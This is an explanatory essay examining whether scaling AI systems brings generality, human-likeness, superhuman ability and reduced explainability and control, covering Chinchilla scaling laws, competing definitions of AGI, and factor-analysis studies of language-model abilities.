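# Scaling, Generality and Human-Likeness in AI, and Whether AI Will Surpass Humans

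## The five claims and what scaling means

Scaling an AI system means increasing its size, the data it learns from, the computation used to train it, or the computation it uses while it answers. Developers have scaled their systems enormously since about 2020, and the systems have become far more capable. Some people predict from this record that more scale will bring broader ability, then something like a human mind, then something beyond it, and that people will understand and control the result less and less. That prediction contains five separate claims.

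1. Scale brings generality. As a system gets more resources, it can do, or learn to do, a wider range of tasks, unfamiliar ones included.
2. Scale brings human-likeness. Larger systems come to resemble people in their judgements, errors, inner representations or ways of learning, which is more than matching people's scores.
3. AI will exceed humans across the general dimensions of intelligence, and not only in single skills such as chess.
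4. Explanation gets harder on the way. People find it harder to give an account of a system's decisions that is both accurate and understandable.
5. Control gets harder on the way. People find it harder to keep a system within the limits they set, and to correct or stop it.

Each of these can be true while the next is false. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes leading systems that answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggle to count the objects in an image. Such systems are quite general, yet hardly anyone has that mix of strengths and weaknesses. A system that reproduced a typical person's answers exactly, mistakes included, would be very human-like but could never outscore that person.

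A system that surpasses humans need not be opaque either. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and its engineers could trace a move back to a search through possible continuations and a rule for scoring positions. An opaque system can still be controlled. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins may work in ways nobody can explain, but its output is a list of coordinates and its operator can switch it off. People can also lose control of a program they understand. Programmers took apart the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988, and understood it within days, but its author could not stop it.

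### Where the chain comes from

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about an "ultraintelligent machine", one that outdoes any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He added a condition. The machine would be the last invention people needed to make only if it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, still cite Good's paper among the foundations for scenarios of very fast AI progress. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system at about the level of a typical human on most cognitive tasks; ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

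Superintelligence usually means an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, a definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom also argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If he is right, a system could far surpass people without ever sharing their values, so the problem of control would remain even if AI never became human-like.

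Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, contributed the emphasis on scale in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he found that researchers first built their own understanding of the task into their programs. Simpler methods, chiefly search and learning, then overtook those programs by making better use of growing computing power. This history supports only part of the chain. Sutton's lesson is about general *methods*, which can still produce narrow systems. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go entirely by playing against itself, but it can play only Go. The lesson is also hard to reconcile with human-likeness, because designers in Sutton's examples made progress when they stopped trying to copy how people think.

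The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy combined the claims about explanation and control in the title of his 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*. He treats all three properties as lasting limits on what people can do with advanced AI.

### Some basic vocabulary

Nearly all of today's general-purpose AI systems are neural networks, which are programs made of simple connected units arranged in layers. Each unit combines the numbers it receives and passes on the result. The network learns as training adjusts the strengths of the connections, which are numbers called parameters. A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text that has been split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

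Pretraining is the first stage and usually needs the most computation. The model goes through the text and learns to predict each next token. Reinforcement learning generally comes later. The model attempts a task, and the training procedure changes its parameters to make rewarded attempts more likely. The reward may come from people's ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. MMLU, for instance, is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Researchers call computation "compute" and count it in single arithmetic operations.

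### Four things called scaling

For some years scaling mostly meant making models larger. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion. Yet their developers trained all three on about the same amount of text, 270 to 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind pointed this out in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and scaled the data instead. Their model Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about the same compute as Gopher and beat it on a large range of tests.

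Training compute depends on model size and data. Pretraining takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. For Chinchilla, this is about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. Reinforcement learning takes additional compute, which this formula leaves out, to generate many attempts and learn from them. It can use that compute without a large new collection of text.

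A model can use more compute at answer time without changing its parameters. It can write a longer chain of thought, which is the working it produces before it answers, or explore several solutions and choose among them. Ord, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes using this extra compute to serve users from using it inside the laboratory as part of a more complex training programme. The second use blurs the line between training and answering. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), likewise describes a field that once emphasised learning during training and now gives a growing role to learning while the model is in use.

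The balance between these four shifted around the end of 2024, when OpenAI introduced its "reasoning" models o1 and o3. Before then, developers improved their systems largely through bigger models, more data and more pretraining compute. In a December 2024 note on o3's results, the chair of *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called its score on one test of abstract reasoning a breakthrough that he and many other experts had thought out of reach until recently. He credited some of the newer models' gains to more computation at test time and to better scaffolding, the software around the model. By October 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) attributed the main advances of the preceding year to reinforcement learning for step-by-step reasoning and more compute at answer time.

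This is an expert reading of the record, and a fairly secure one, but no experiment has cleanly separated the causes of the gains, because developers change several things at once. Pretraining also kept growing, and the four largest training runs up to October 2025 all produced models published that year. Pretraining also seems to affect how much reinforcement learning can achieve. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that models with lower prediction error in pretraining tended to solve a larger share of problems at the first attempt after reinforcement learning, with correlations of −0.93 to −0.99 between the error and that share.

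Reinforcement learning also follows a different kind of curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve, in which the success rate rises with compute and then levels off at a maximum. In a run of 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip), the early part of the curve closely predicted the later results. Developers can therefore forecast the gains from more reinforcement learning with a given training recipe, though the forecast may be that few gains remain.

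### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that estimates a model's prediction error from its size and the amount of its training data. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that this error falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, which means that each doubling of one of these resources shrinks the error by the same proportion. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, while details such as the network's width and depth hardly mattered within a wide range.

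Hoffmann and colleagues put size and data into one formula, which they fitted to more than 400 models:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the average prediction error. It is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging over the text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable, and no amount of scale removes it. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The constants A, B, α and β come from the fit, and the exponents α and β determine how fast the two extra losses shrink as N and D grow.

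The published constants of 2022 turned out to be faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of the original figures and fitted the formula again. Their constants differed, and the original team confirmed the reason: its fitting program had averaged errors where it should have summed them, and so it stopped too early. Rounding in the printed paper made matters worse. For Chinchilla itself, with N = 70 billion and D = 1.4 trillion, the two sets of constants (2022 without the rounding) give these values:

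| Part of the formula | 2022 constants | 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A/N^α | 406.4/N^0.3392 = 0.0852 | 482.01/N^0.3478 = 0.0815 |
| B/D^β | 410.7/D^0.2849 = 0.1423 | 2085.43/D^0.3658 = 0.0752 |
| L | 1.9209 | 1.9739 |

The totals differ by less than 3%, but the data term is nearly twice as large in the 2022 column, which changes the advice to developers. For a fixed budget, meaning a fixed product of N and D, the loss is lowest where α times the size term equals β times the data term. The 2024 constants give 0.0283 and 0.0275, almost equal, so Chinchilla was close to the best split. The 2022 constants give 0.0289 and 0.0405, which would mean that Chinchilla needed a smaller network and more text. Besiroglu and colleagues put the optimum at about 20 tokens per parameter on their constants and about 70 on the old ones. Chinchilla's ratio was 20, and the two other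 methods in the 2022 paper also supported a ratio near 20. The corrected formula therefore agrees with the paper's main conclusion, while the original formula did not.

That conclusion was that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues had advised making the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger, while Hoffmann and colleagues would multiply each by about 3.2. They traced part of the disagreement to the earlier experiments, which used the same number of training tokens and the same learning-rate schedule for every model, and so made short training runs look worse than they needed to. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the newer guidance held under various changes to the method. Still, *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, shows that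 choices in training setup and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers leave out details needed to reproduce their results. Even in the 2024 fit, the standard error of B is more than half of B, so the rule about proportions deserves more trust than any single constant.

The formula also shows how slowly the error falls. With the 2024 constants, doubling both Chinchilla's parameters and its training tokens, which takes four times the compute, lowers the predicted error from 1.974 to 1.940, and most of the remaining error is E.

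A small change in loss can accompany a large change in what a model can do. With the 2024 constants, the formula predicts a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla. At those losses, Gopher would give the correct next token a probability of about 13.5% on (geometric) average, and Chinchilla about 13.9%. On MMLU, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven percentage points above Gopher. The formula does not predict this difference in scores, so researchers have to test models to find out how loss relates to each ability. Genewein and colleagues consider scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range, and note cases where the simple ones break down.

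The law describes average error over a body of text, and it has no term for generality, human-likeness or control. The average can fall because a model improves a little at everything or a great deal at a few things. A model can also get better at predicting human writing using methods that no person uses. Two models with the same pretraining loss may differ completely in whether they obey an instruction to stop, because developers shape much of that behaviour with later training that N and D do not describe.

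## What it means for an intelligence to be general

Scaling laws have no term for generality, so anyone who claims that scale brings generality needs another way to define and measure it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares three of the most cited recent definitions and concludes that each measures a different quantity, so a system can be general under one but not another.

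*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), a position paper co-written by the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, sorts definitions of general intelligence by two questions. The first is whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them. A calculator does arithmetic without learning it, while a newborn can learn a language despite being able to do almost nothing at birth. The second is which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do.

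### Every computable environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter chose the widest range of tasks. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they reviewed psychologists' definitions and boiled them down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent takes actions, and the environment responds with observations and a reward, a number for how good the agent's situation is. Almost any game, puzzle or test fits this scheme. Their formula is:

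Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent π. E is the set of all computable environments, those whose behaviour a computer program can describe, in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in the environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The agent's score is the weighted sum of its expected rewards in all the environments in E, with simple environments counting most. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

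Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They gave simpler environments more weight because they consider it intelligent to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

The measure sets no passing score. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, gets the highest possible score, and nobody can calculate K exactly. Legg and Hutter could still rank some simple agents. Deep Blue scores very low, below a program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards, because the table helps a little in a huge number of environments. Legg and Hutter did not know how well a human would score, since much of the brain is specialised for information from the human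 senses.

The length of the shortest program also depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. They point out that switching machines changes the length by at most a fixed number of bits, and by only a few if both machines are reasonable. But an environment's weight depends exponentially on this length, so a difference of 20 bits can change the weight by a factor of about a million. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) describes his proof that for any environment, some reference machine makes every agent's score depend almost entirely on that environment. The choice of machine can therefore favour particular tasks, which the formula was meant to avoid. A rule such as "use the simplest machine" might help, but *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) describes the choice as highly nontrivial.

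### New skills from little experience

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. The measure must account for the system's priors (its built-in knowledge), its experience, and how much the new situations differ from those it practised on. If two systems start with similar priors and get the same practice on tasks not known in advance, the one that ends up more skilled counts as more intelligent.

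Chollet does not count skill itself as intelligence, because developers can produce skill by writing the solution into the program or by supplying so much training data that nearly every situation resembles a stored one. OpenAI Five trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, non-champion players had found ways to beat it reliably.

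Chollet distinguishes several degrees of generalisation. A program that sorts new photographs of cats and dogs generalises locally, while a robot that can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen generalises broadly. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Chollet uses "generality" for extreme generalisation within the range of human experience. He rejects Legg and Hutter's absolute scale and argues that people can measure intelligence only over a stated range of tasks.

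Experience is hard to define for a language model. In Chollet's formal model, the "intelligent system" is the procedure that trains a network, and the finished network is only a "skill program". On that reading, pretraining on trillions of tokens is experience, and the system learns very inefficiently. One could instead treat pretraining as the model's inheritance, like evolution for humans, and measure only how quickly the finished model learns a new game. The same model might then look very efficient, although Chollet would object that its priors are far richer than a person's. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency. Chollet presents his definition as useful, not as the only true one.

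### Matching people

Other definitions compare systems with people and look mainly at what a system can already do. In their 2023 paper "Levels of AGI", Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid that classifies systems by performance and breadth. Performance rises from "emerging" through "competent", meaning at least as good as the median skilled adult, to "superhuman". Breadth is either narrow or general, where general means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. According to Aguilera Briones, the grid places frontier language models at "emerging AGI", while "competent AGI" comes closest to what most people had meant by AGI. Morris and colleagues made that placement for the models of 2023.

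The most detailed human yardstick comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. By their definition, an AI counts as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To test for it they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. It has a general factor at the top, broad abilities below it and many narrow abilities below those. Hendrycks and colleagues score ten broad abilities, leave out physical ones such as movement and touch, and give each a maximum of 10 points. They published these scores:

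| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total (%) | 27 | 57 |

Long-term memory storage is the ability to keep learning from recent experience, such as recalling today what a user explained yesterday. Both models scored zero on it, and they also lost points on retrieval because they often made up facts. Developers can hide such gaps by giving a model a search engine or a very long text to work from. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions".

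The total depends heavily on how the domains are weighted and combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that it is an arithmetic mean, so a strong domain can make up for a missing one. The paper gives GPT-5 58%, though the ten published scores add up to 57. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores, GPT-5's zero in memory would make its total zero. Chollet argued in 2019 that tests of generality should leave out acquired abilities such as reading and writing. Without general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, GPT-4 gets 9 of the remaining 70 points (13%) and GPT-5 gets 28 (40%), so the progress is still large but the scores are lower. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable, and recommend publishing the score for every domain along with the total.

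Hendrycks and colleagues do not seem to have scored any later model. In August 2026 their official web page still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) takes its frontier-model scores from their paper. The 57% is therefore the score of one 2025 model and is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a system qualifies by how well it does jobs, whatever its mix of abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues object to conflating generality with economic value, since a narrow product like the iPhone can earn billions. This objection is stronger against a profit target than against the charter, because doing most economically valuable work involves many different tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues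 argue that the definition is hard to apply in practice because evaluators would have to test a system on an ever-growing list of tasks.

### Whether humans are general

Several of these definitions take human beings as the model of a general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues think this is a mistake. Their case has three premises:

1. Evolution shaped people for a narrow range of tasks, those that mattered for survival in the physical world. Walking feels easy and chess feels hard, but computers mastered chess long before they could walk well.
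2. Outside that range, even the best human performance is weak. Many people regard Magnus Carlsen as the greatest chess player ever, yet a program that plays far better than he does is no longer difficult to write.
3. No learner is best at every problem. Goldfeder and colleagues use this premise mainly against the idea of a universal learner, but it applies to people too.

One view is that people are specialists who adapt very well within a limited range. On this view, people seem general to themselves because they judge generality by human tasks and cannot see their own blind spots.

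Chollet accepts much of this. People can find nearly the shortest route through a small set of points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest. They can solve puzzles in two dimensions, have more trouble with three and cannot solve them in four. But he points out that human abilities extend far beyond the tasks that shaped them, to linear algebra and playing the piano. The fact that our abilities evolved for a narrow range of tasks does not prove that they are narrow. The chess premise is also weak, because it concerns how well people play one game rather than the range of things they can do. Carlsen is worse than a machine at chess, but he learned a game that evolution never prepared him for, and he can learn others.

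Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, offers what he calls a proof that humans are not general intelligences. He counts an agent as general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. Machines can already learn things that he believes no unaided person could, such as estimating someone's age and smoking status from a retinal image, or recovering passwords from the sound of typing. He also cites a thought experiment of LeCun's, in which a surgeon scrambles the roughly one million fibres of an infant's optic nerve in a fixed but random way. All the information would still reach the brain, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the visual cortex is wired for neighbouring fibres to carry neighbouring points of the image.

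The conclusion follows from the definition, but the definition is extremely demanding. If two agents can each learn one thing that the other cannot, neither is general. Yampolskiy accepts this and equates AGI with superintelligence, so a human-level system cannot count as AGI. Anyone who uses AGI in the usual sense can grant his whole argument and still ask when a machine will have as broad a range of abilities as a person.

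Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered LeCun in December 2025, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the two argue that LeCun's side confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which means acting well in every computable environment. They use "general intelligence" to mean that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that humans have neither kind of intelligence. They consider it far from obvious that brains could compute anything even in principle, and they argue that even if brains could, real people have finite memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

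That reply is correct, but by its standard every physical system is narrow, including any AI that people will ever build. For example, a rule that turns 100 yes-or-no facts into a yes-or-no answer is a table with 2^100 entries, about 10^30. Almost none of these tables can be compressed, so no computer could store a typical one. We therefore can't distinguish general systems from specialised ones by the fraction of all possible problems they can handle. The useful comparison is over problems that somebody might face, and people can handle a very wide range of those, with some definite gaps.

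### The no-free-lunch objection

The premise that no learner is best at everything comes from a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem shows that any two search algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that a truly general AI is not feasible.

The theorem averages over all possible problems with equal weight, and its conclusion depends on this assumption. Suppose a learner sees that the first three lights in a row of four are on and has to predict the fourth. If all 16 on-off patterns are equally likely, the fourth light is on half the time, and no method can beat guessing. But if "all on" happens nine times as often as "three on, then off", a learner who predicts "on" is right 90% of the time. Learning works when the world has regularities and the learner's assumptions fit them.

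The real world has regularities, as Chollet points out in discussing the theorem. Yampolskiy cites the physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues, who argue that physics favours the kinds of simple patterns that neural networks learn well. The theorem does not refute Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence either, because their measure gives simple environments more weight instead of weighting all environments equally. No computer can run their ideal agent, but that limit does not come from the theorem. Yampolskiy also suggests that the theorem would not apply to an AI that can choose among many algorithms, but a procedure for choosing among algorithms is itself an algorithm, so the theorem still applies.

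The practical argument of Goldfeder and colleagues is that a system that spreads finite energy over endless tasks has almost nothing left for each, and that training on several tasks at once can make a network worse at some of them. Their main example is AlphaFold, which greatly improved the prediction of protein shapes by concentrating on that one problem. They see no conflict with Sutton's bitter lesson, since a system can do without human knowledge about proteins and still benefit from training only on proteins. This is a good reason to expect specialists to perform better when resources are equal and the tasks have little in common. But as Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge, learning one task can help with another when the tasks share structure. Breadth then reduces performance much less, and the size of the reduction has to be measured by experiment because the theorem does not determine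 it.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), a system that could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. They measure it by how fast it learns new tasks. This goal is more ambitious than most definitions of AGI, so the disagreement is partly about the word "general". They leave "useful" undefined, so an evaluator does not know which tasks to include. Measuring speed alone is also a problem because developers can increase it by building in knowledge, which is why Chollet's measure accounts for priors.

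### Three hard cases

| Definition | Do or learn? | Which tasks? | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Universal Intelligence* | Both, since the agent must discover each environment while it earns reward | Every computable environment, simple ones weighted most | A higher sum, with no pass mark |
| *On the Measure of Intelligence* | Learn | New tasks within human experience | Learning as efficiently as people from similar priors |
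| Morris and colleagues | Mostly do | A wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | At least the median skilled adult, for "competent AGI" |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Mostly do | Ten cognitive domains | 100% |
| OpenAI | Do | Economically valuable work | Outperforming humans at most of it |
| Goldfeder and colleagues (SAI) | Learn | Anything humans can do, and other useful tasks | Exceeding humans, and learning fast |

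A chess engine is not general under any definition in the table, although Morris and colleagues would rate its performance very highly in their narrow column.

The definitions disagree about a system that passes every known exam but cannot learn a new game. It fails on SAI and on Chollet's measure, because the developers knew the exams in advance and the system acquires no new skills. It would also do poorly on Legg and Hutter's measure, since an agent that cannot learn from reward misses even simple patterns that its built-in knowledge does not cover. On the ten-domain test, it would score 89% if it lost only the 10 points for long-term memory storage and the single point for adapting to feedback. That is short of AGI but far above GPT-5. Its place on the grid of Morris and colleagues depends on how strictly a judge requires the ability to learn new skills. Exams alone could not show whether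 it meets OpenAI's definition, because someone would have to test whether it could do most jobs, and many jobs involve learning new procedures.

Aguilera Briones found a similar split using a simplified test claim, that current AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under the approaches of Morris, Hendrycks and Chollet, and it couldn't be judged under the economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person chose and scored the definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the split is more informative than any individual verdict.

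A system that can learn anything, but slowly, gets nearly the opposite results. Chollet would credit it with enormous scope and very low efficiency. It meets the wording of SAI, since it can eventually exceed people at any task, but it does badly on speed, which is SAI's own measure. Under the definitions based on doing, the system fails if it is tested before it has learned the tasks. Afterwards it can pass most of the tests, except those that require speed.

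Legg and Hutter's formula ignores computation time, so an agent can think for a century before each move without lowering its score. But needing many attempts to learn can lower its score a lot. In one of their example environments, the agent earns reward by alternating between two actions, and the available reward halves at every step. An agent that works out the rule only after ten steps has about 0.1% of the total left to earn. The same agent could still do very well in environments where the rewards come later.

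## Whether a model's abilities rise together as it scales

Psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe a pattern in many people's test scores, not the range of things one person can do. Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Later researchers found the same pattern, called the positive manifold, in many cultures and in dogs and orangutans. The average correlation between people's scores on different tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 1 means two sets of scores rise in perfect step and 0 means they show no tendency to rise together.

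Several teams have repeated this exercise with language models instead of people. They test whether a model that is better at mathematics is usually also better at reading, programming and law, and some also test whether larger models are better at all four. If scale improved only a few abilities, bigger models would become more capable without becoming more general.

### From many scores to one factor

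The analysis starts with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test. The researcher rescales every column so that its average is 0 and its variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread, is 1. Principal component analysis then finds the first component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much of the total variance as possible. If all its weights are positive, it serves as an overall score, because a model gets a high value by doing well across the tests. The second component captures as much of the remaining variance as possible, and so on.

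Suppose there are K tests and every pair correlates at r. All the tests then get the same weight, and the first component explains this share of the variance:

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

The formula comes from adding up the K columns. Their sum has a variance of K + K(K − 1)r, since each column contributes 1 and each ordered pair of columns contributes r. Dividing by K, so that the squared weights add up to 1, gives the first component a variance of 1 + (K − 1)r. The total variance in the table is K, so the first component's share is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. Four tests that correlate at 0.9 give (1 + 2.7)/4, or 92.5%. Four unrelated tests give 25%, even though they have no common dimension. Twelve tests that correlate at 0.45, as people's tests do, give about 50%. When the correlations differ from pair to pair, putting their average into the formula gives the lowest share that the first component can have.

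Factor analysis is a related method for separating what the tests share from each test's noise and peculiarities. It usually gives somewhat lower percentages, so figures from the two methods are only roughly comparable. A general factor is a single dimension, found by either method, that accounts for most of the variation.

### What researchers found in language models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56. They settled on three factors, which together explained 82% of the variance: comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). They concluded that the abilities of language models are "not monolithic". But the average correlation implies that the first component alone explains at least 57% of the variance, so the scores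 also contain a strong common dimension. The number of factors that researchers report depends partly on how they divide up that dimension.

Larger models tended to score higher on all three abilities. The logarithm of model size correlated at 0.70 with comprehension, 0.51 with reasoning and 0.49 with language modelling. Models given instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests, tended to reason better (a correlation of 0.44) but predict text worse (−0.50). GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, had the highest language-modelling score of all 29 models but a below-average reasoning score, while a tuned version of GPT-3 was far ahead in reasoning. Scale seems to raise these abilities together, but developers can also make them diverge. The details are uncertain because there were only 29 models and the statistical fit was poor, although a second method gave much the same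 three factors.

A year later, Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied far more models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They took 3,862 from a public leaderboard and removed near-copies, leaving 591. Scores on the 12 tests all correlated positively with one another, at 0.73 on average, and a general factor explained 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people. A smaller second factor combined knowledge and reading.

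The comparison with people makes the models' general factor look stronger than it is. Nine of the 12 tests consisted of questions from a single exam, MMLU, and none measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. Similar tests correlate more strongly with one another. The tests were also long, which reduces random error and so raises correlations. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, which is still higher than in people.

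Ilić and Gignac also found a correlation of 0.54 between general-factor scores and parameter counts, which means size accounts for about 29% of the variance in scores. The scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters, levelled off, and then climbed slowly beyond 30 billion. On the knowledge and reading factor, scores stopped improving with size at around 15 to 20 billion parameters. These diminishing returns fit the scaling laws, and Ilić and Gignac add that a larger network gains less without more training text. Only ten of the models had more than 80 billion parameters, so these results are limited evidence about the largest systems.

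More recent models still show a general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, March 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks and found one factor that explained 75% of the variance and correlated with every benchmark at more than 0.76. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (Holm, Hansen and Nielsen, 2024) found a similar pattern in Danish, where one component explained 75% of the variance across eight tasks, including questions from Denmark's citizenship test. One exception was a Danish specialist model with only 1.1 billion parameters, which wrote well but failed at knowledge and understanding.

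Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use on people and gave them to ten models. On one test, a set of picture puzzles in which the model has to find the missing piece of a pattern, scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks. The researchers take their result partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. Ten models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but the result suggests that a general factor found with one set of tests may not extend to an unfamiliar kind of test.

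### A weaker factor after reasoning models?

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute examined whether the general factor has changed over time. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, and compared four periods using MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The fourth column below shows the result of applying the formula to his average correlations.

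| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share from the formula | Share Krakauer reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92.5% | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 57% | 64% |

Krakauer argues that every ability improved together until early 2024 because developers followed the same recipe, building larger networks and training them on more data. They then began to specialise. Models that write long chains of thought gained most on hard mathematics and science, while others relied more on stored knowledge. If he is right, the older kind of scaling made abilities rise together, and newer uses of compute are making them diverge.

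The 64% figure is very weak evidence for this because it comes from only four models. With so few models, some scores line up by chance, and even four unrelated tests would give a first component that explains more than half the variance on average. Krakauer calls his results provisional and says he cannot statistically confirm a second factor. The fall from 92% to 80% is a little better supported, but it still compares only eight models with seven.

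Saturation could also produce the decline. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models get nearly everything right, and Krakauer notes that their scores then vary too little to be useful. If three models score 91%, 92% and 93%, a few badly written questions can decide their order. The benchmark's correlation with other tests will then fall even if the models' abilities still rise together. Krakauer argues that the decline cannot come from newer models being better at everything, since the models within each period are close in age. That argument answers a different objection well, but it doesn't rule out saturation.

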